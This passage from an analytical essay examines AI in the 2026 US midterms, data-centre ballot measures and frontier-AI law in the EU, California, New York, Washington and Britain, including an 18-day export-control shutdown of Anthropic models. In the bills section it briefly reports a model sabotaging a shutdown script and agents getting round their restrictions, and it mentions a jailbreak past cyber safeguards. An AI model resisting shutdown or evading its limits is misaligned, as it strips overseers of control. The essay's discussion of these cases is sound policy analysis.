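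Party explains nearly all of this. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and both networks did well with the Democrats they backed and badly with the Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, backed the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, although commentators widely described the year as a disaster for Leading the Future.

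The populist groups, which want to make the industry's money a liability, opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Guardrails Alliance opposed five and Tomorrow Together six, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, whose defeats a swing to the Democrats might explain. Such a swing plainly can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California, but one race is too little to establish that the groups' spending decided it.

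Backing candidates in safe seats can make a political fund's record look better than it is. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which the AI funds took as their model, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donating to a certain winner may still earn gratitude, but it doesn't show that the donor can change a result. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee a win either. White also reports that cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to help Husted, nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent on all races combined, and he lost.

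Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure whether voters had punished members of Congress for supporting AI. Its journalists scored every member from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. That figure means little unless we also know how many of the House Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores.

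### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence of voters' views because people were voting on a question rather than for a party. By Gage's count, the industry lost 40 of 41 measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason counts two industry wins. Most of the measures proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large companies seeking tax breaks there, according to reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

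Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these places were not a random sample. But national polls also show majority opposition. In a May Gallup poll reported by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In Navigator's polling, opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

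The reasons people gave have little to do with catastrophe. Boudreau reports that the most common worry, chosen by 44%, was that data centres would use too much energy and raise utility bills. Scarce water came next at 38%, followed by a less reliable electricity supply at 29% and secretive approvals at 24%. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). These are all objections to the data centres themselves, so a person could vote for a ban in Edgewater while believing that the models inside are harmless.

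The figure that campaigners quote most comes from NBC's exit poll. Gage reports that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *Reason* reports that the question covered only AI data centres. If *Reason* is right, the figure doesn't measure how much voters care about AI in general. Either way, voters could call as many issues crucial as they liked. When NBC asked people in October to name the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres.

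CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in the network's own exit poll again called data centres a major factor, but that they were not the most important issue. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The issue was a real concern for those Republicans, but its salience was low, since it did not change whom they voted for.

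Some Democrats may still have gained from the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that candidates who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The campaign group Climate Power, which released the poll, has an interest in persuading Democrats to oppose data centres. Before the election, many of Navigator's respondents trusted neither party to handle the issue.

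The election therefore shows that many Americans will vote against a data centre near their homes, and that AI had become a normal campaign subject. It gives almost no evidence of whether voters want Congress to act on catastrophic risk, because hardly anyone asked them about it.

### Will the anger carry catastrophic risk with it?

Public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children may help people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. On their account, campaigns about jobs and children would make AI a more prominent issue and lead politicians to feel a demand to act, which could also support rules against the largest risks. Voters can help open what Kingdon calls a policy window without having read the proposal that is then adopted.

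Politicians might also come to support AI safety laws by misreading voters. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, a column published two days after the election, Spicer (2026) argued that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's accord on AI into law before 2028. Most of the evidence points to power bills and an unpopular president as the reasons for Republican losses. But if enough Republicans believe they lost seats over AI safety, some will want a safety law to show voters.

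The influence of campaign money depends even less on what voters think about extinction. A super PAC influences many legislators it never spends money on, because they fear being its next target. Leading the Future's defeats should weaken that fear. The populists' eleven wins out of eleven may make legislators fear them instead. The Democratic swing probably explains most of those wins, but nervous incumbents are unlikely to wait for proof of what caused them.

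The main objection is that anger about data centres leads legislatures to regulate the data centres rather than the models trained in them. A legislature can respond to complaints about electricity by making companies pay for their own power, and to complaints about water by tightening permits. A frontier lab could accept both, build in the next county and train the same model, while legislators tell voters they have dealt with AI. Congress also has limited attention, and the bill that the House speaker chose to take up after Coxon's warning was about data centres.

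Supporters of an alliance can reply that some remedies overlap. A long halt to data center construction across a large state could slow the growth of computing power, which some people who fear superintelligence would welcome. But local bans mostly affect where companies build, since they can go to other states or countries. Anger about jobs or children seems a more promising basis for an alliance than anger about electricity, because it concerns what the models do. A rule that makes developers test their models, or pay for the harm they cause, could cover both a chatbot that manipulates teenagers and a system that escapes control.

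The data centre issue could also divide the parties over AI safety. In Newsweek's scores, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a five-point scale, with higher scores closer to the booster end. Members' records on safety have mostly not divided along party lines, but that could change if politicians come to treat AI as mainly a question of data centres. This could happen even though majorities of both parties' voters oppose a data centre near home.

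Local complaints about AI seem more likely to displace concern about catastrophe than to help it when they have an easy remedy of their own, as complaints about power bills do. People worried about catastrophe are more likely to benefit from politicians losing their fear of industry money, but that benefit will last only until a well-funded group wins a close race. Pollsters could directly test whether opposition to data centres is linked to support for limits on AI. They could ask opponents of a local data centre whether they would accept one that paid for its own power and water, and then whether they would still want limits on the models it trains.

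## From attention to binding rules

Politicians sacrifice little by talking about catastrophic AI risk, and the 2026 elections did little to show them whether voters wanted more than talk. The top two levels of uptake, binding rules and action that requires the government to sacrifice something, are harder to reach. By December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules on frontier models, New York had a law about to take effect, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The US commerce secretary imposed the harshest restriction on any frontier model by letter in June 2026. Three months later, President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax.

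### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can add other models to this category. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. The code of practice that helps them comply names loss of control as one of the risks to assess.

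These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Commission's AI Office as the only body that may enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or up to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

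The AI Office has used these powers gently so far. Its officials prefer to discuss a developer's safety practices in "technical compliance dialogues" before taking formal action. The Commission has also sent AI labs its first requests for information, which concern security and are not findings that a company has broken the law. It is doubtful that the office could handle a serious dispute with a developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

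The EU did delay part of the act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, in November 2025, and that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June 2026. The package postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices and toys, have until August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the duties for models with systemic risk stayed on their original timetable.

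The EU postponed many of its protections against present harms but kept its rules on catastrophe. The simplest explanation for the delay is that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, though critics who call the fear of catastrophe a distraction could cite it. The rules on high-risk uses also affect thousands of European businesses, while the rules on systemic risk affect a handful of developers, most of them American, so European governments can keep the systemic-risk rules with little difficulty apart from friction with Washington. These rules are clearly binding, but they will require a significant sacrifice from Europe only if the Commission orders the withdrawal of a model that European companies rely on.

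### California and New York

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, submit to yearly audits and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. The legislature passed the bill over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even if they weren't used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

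Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended rules based mainly on disclosure. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

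Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who report dangers. The leading labs already published such plans, so the law's main addition is to make it illegal for a lab to ignore its own plan or lie about it. But a company may weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

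New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law, then signed it in December 2025. Its requirements were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine | Can officials stop a model? |
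|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models have systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Those with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

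For a company with revenue of $500 million, California's top fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's sales. In both California and New York, legislators first approved a power to keep dangerous models off the market, and the governor removed it. The duty to disclose survived. Disclosure is useful because officials can't act on incidents they never hear about, but neither state gave anyone the authority to halt a model because of what a report contains. The labs had to pay for some lawyers and paperwork, and the two states gave up very little.

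### The attempt to override the states

Even these laws have faced federal attempts to preempt them. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The proposal included no federal safety rule to replace them.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the state laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and a state's own purchases of AI, but not for catastrophic risk. The only state law he mentioned was Colorado's, which deals with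 discrimination by algorithms.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order; Congress must override it or a court must strike it down. The order therefore left SB 53 standing and did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act days later. Its main effect was to make passing such laws riskier, especially for states that need the broadband money. California and New York are rich enough to take that risk, but a poorer state might not be.

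### A voluntary review

Trump's administration wanted fewer state rules, but after the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, officials began to plan a federal system for reviewing frontier models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but The Next Web reported that he cancelled the ceremony because he thought the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The Next Web calls the 90-day review mandatory, but BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes only a longer period of access.

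Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of how well they can carry out or assist cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as power grid operators or banks. These partners get the models before the public and can use them to repair their own systems. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

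According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already given models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for voluntary testing. The order added a role for the intelligence agency and early access for trusted partners. The classified test measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but skilled at deceiving the people who supervise it.

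### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for general use, about a week after the order. Three days later, at 5:21pm on 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody.

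The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

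A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, complaining that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about Fable's vulnerabilities and had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, the company's attitude mattered at least as much as the vulnerabilities.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had not used either power this way before. It had never treated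 an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department power over such remote access, which suggests they thought it had none.

Lawyers disagreed about how weak the legal basis was. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the regulation concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick had shut out all foreigners, including people in allied countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other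 agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models had been offline to the public for 18 days.

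On the day of the exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It added that it did not want this government vetting to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration allowed a general release in July.

Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that after watching a rival lose its best product, a company cannot freely refuse a request. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require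 public reasons and access to the courts. It fears that officials could otherwise favour a friendly company or deny a political opponent early access.

The administration completed its review framework in early August but kept it secret, and it was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some tests should stay classified but argues that developers need a public standard to know whether the review applies to them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models once a company has released them. It relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that.

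### Was the June order an uptake of catastrophic risk?

The June order is hard to place on the scale of uptake. It bound Anthropic, which lost sales, and Anthropic's customers lost tools they were using. An administration devoted to American dominance in AI also took two of the best American models off the market. If officials did this to prevent a catastrophe, the order belongs on the top level.

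Their reasons are less clear. Fear of misuse is consistent with the reported jailbreak and with the request to OpenAI, which was not in a dispute with the government. Fear of foreign powers is consistent with the regulation that Lutnick cited, but restrictions meant only to keep a rival country behind do not count as uptake. A grudge against Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting in court since March, would explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI, its main rival, a polite request. The usual evidence of a real sacrifice is one part of government overruling another, and that is missing here because nobody asked the other agencies.

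The most likely explanation is that officials did fear cyberattacks, and distrust of Anthropic determined how harshly they acted. A cyberattack on hospitals or power grids could kill many people, so cyberattacks are partly a catastrophic risk. But officials never said publicly that they expected an attack on that scale. The order is best classed as a costly action against misuse, taken for mixed motives. It provides no evidence that officials have taken up the risk of losing control of AI.

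It is also compatible with Trump's posts in September, because someone can believe that a model is a dangerous weapon in the wrong hands and still think it absurd that the model might turn on everybody. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the letter as steps towards the securitisation of frontier AI, which move the question of access out of open politics. In the Copenhagen School's account of securitisation, speakers have to persuade an audience, but Lutnick did not need to, because an existing statute arguably gave him the power.

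### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on developing superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

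The ban would cover both superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, abilities that the sponsors regard as signs that a system is becoming uncontrollable. One example in the announcement is the ability to subvert a shutdown command. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that this would criminalise today's AI. The objection has some merit. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got round the restrictions on them. If one such episode is enough for a model to fall under the ban, several models on sale would probably be illegal.

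The sponsors may intend this, since Casar wants an immediate ban on systems too powerful to control. But people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. An engineer risking 20 years in prison would want to know how often a model must resist shutdown to be banned, in what kind of test, and whether a developer who finds and fixes the problem is still guilty. A badly drafted rule could discourage companies from looking for the problem. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

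Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a more modest measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress counts it and the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as early attempts to settle how a government may restrict a model. An off switch is easier to define than superintelligence, and members who disagree about extinction can both support one. It would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, and would do little about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded or a system that has copied itself elsewhere. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and according to Sanders and Casar, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July.

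Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, began by seeking looser regulation of AI companies. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let them apply for waivers from federal regulations for two years at a time, for up to ten years. Applicants would have to explain the risks to health and consumers, but the bill was not about catastrophic risk. A year later he was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, a large shift at least in what he was willing to discuss.

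Smaller bills would mainly give officials more information. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits and security tests of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press. None of these bills had become law by early December.

### A ban that Downing Street rejected

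In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later, in a letter published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signers, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signers came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. There were fewer of them than for ControlAI's earlier, more general statement, as one would expect for a specific ban, though parliamentarians may also have had less time to sign the letter.

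The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which left it little chance of becoming law. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill hardly any debating time, and such bills almost never pass without ministers' help. Its second reading was set for 13 November. But Burnham accepted the other half of the request, promising to use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement. That promise carried little political risk at home, whereas a British ban would have mainly affected Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and is the country's strongest basis for claiming to be at the frontier of AI.

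In July 2024, Labour ministers had also promised a milder law that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but they repeatedly put off the bill. Britain has probably done more than any other country to test frontier models, but it has not given its testers the power to stop a release.

### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

Governments have agreed on even less internationally. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are standing bodies, the third level of uptake. The panel summarises research for governments but does not recommend policy, and its remit excludes military uses, including some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked UN members only to explore creating an institution for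 verification, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in any case.

An institution of that kind would need the United States and China, neither of which joined the call. The clearest commitment between them on catastrophic AI risk is still the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, a political statement with no inspections or penalties. Limits on training frontier models would be much harder to agree, because each government would want to check what was happening in the other's data centres and would have to give up an advantage it is spending heavily to get.

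### Why so little became law

Congress's committees explain part of the gap. A broad bill has to pass through several of them, since none is responsible for loss of control. This would also explain why the strongest American action came from the Commerce Department, which already had a statute and an export bureau. But Britain's ministers, who control the parliamentary timetable and had no such obstacle, still rejected one law and delayed another.

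There is more evidence for the influence of lobbying. The draft order's 90 days were cut to 30 after companies objected, and California and New York both dropped their power to block a release after the industry campaigned against it. But the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, even though preemption was the industry's best-funded campaign. Lobbyists seem to be better at weakening rules than at preventing them, perhaps because few people outside the negotiations notice changes such as the cut from 90 days to 30.

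American officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent often cite China as the reason not to slow down. The binding rules come from Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, where politicians do not have to worry about losing a war. This is weak evidence that fear of a rival prevents regulation, because there are only a few cases and Brussels regulates most things. Fear of China also did not stop Washington from restricting Anthropic's models in June, and the legal basis was partly the risk that Chinese spies would use them. Fear of a rival therefore seems to determine which rules a government will accept, making it readier to restrict who can use a model than what anyone may build.

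Some legislators also sincerely doubt that they know what rule would help. Nobody yet knows at what level of ability a model becomes uncontrollable, and tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Newsom's veto message and the argument over precursor traits were both about where to draw the line. Legislators can require disclosure without answering that question, which is probably the main reason they have chosen disclosure laws. Doubt is a weaker excuse for having no regulator at all, since the EU faced the same uncertainty and gave an office the power to judge models case by case.

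These explanations predict different outcomes in 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and can create the select committee they asked for, which would remove much of the jurisdiction problem. Lobbyists, China and the uncertainty about where to draw the line will remain. If the committee meets for a year and reports no bill, jurisdiction was not the main obstacle.
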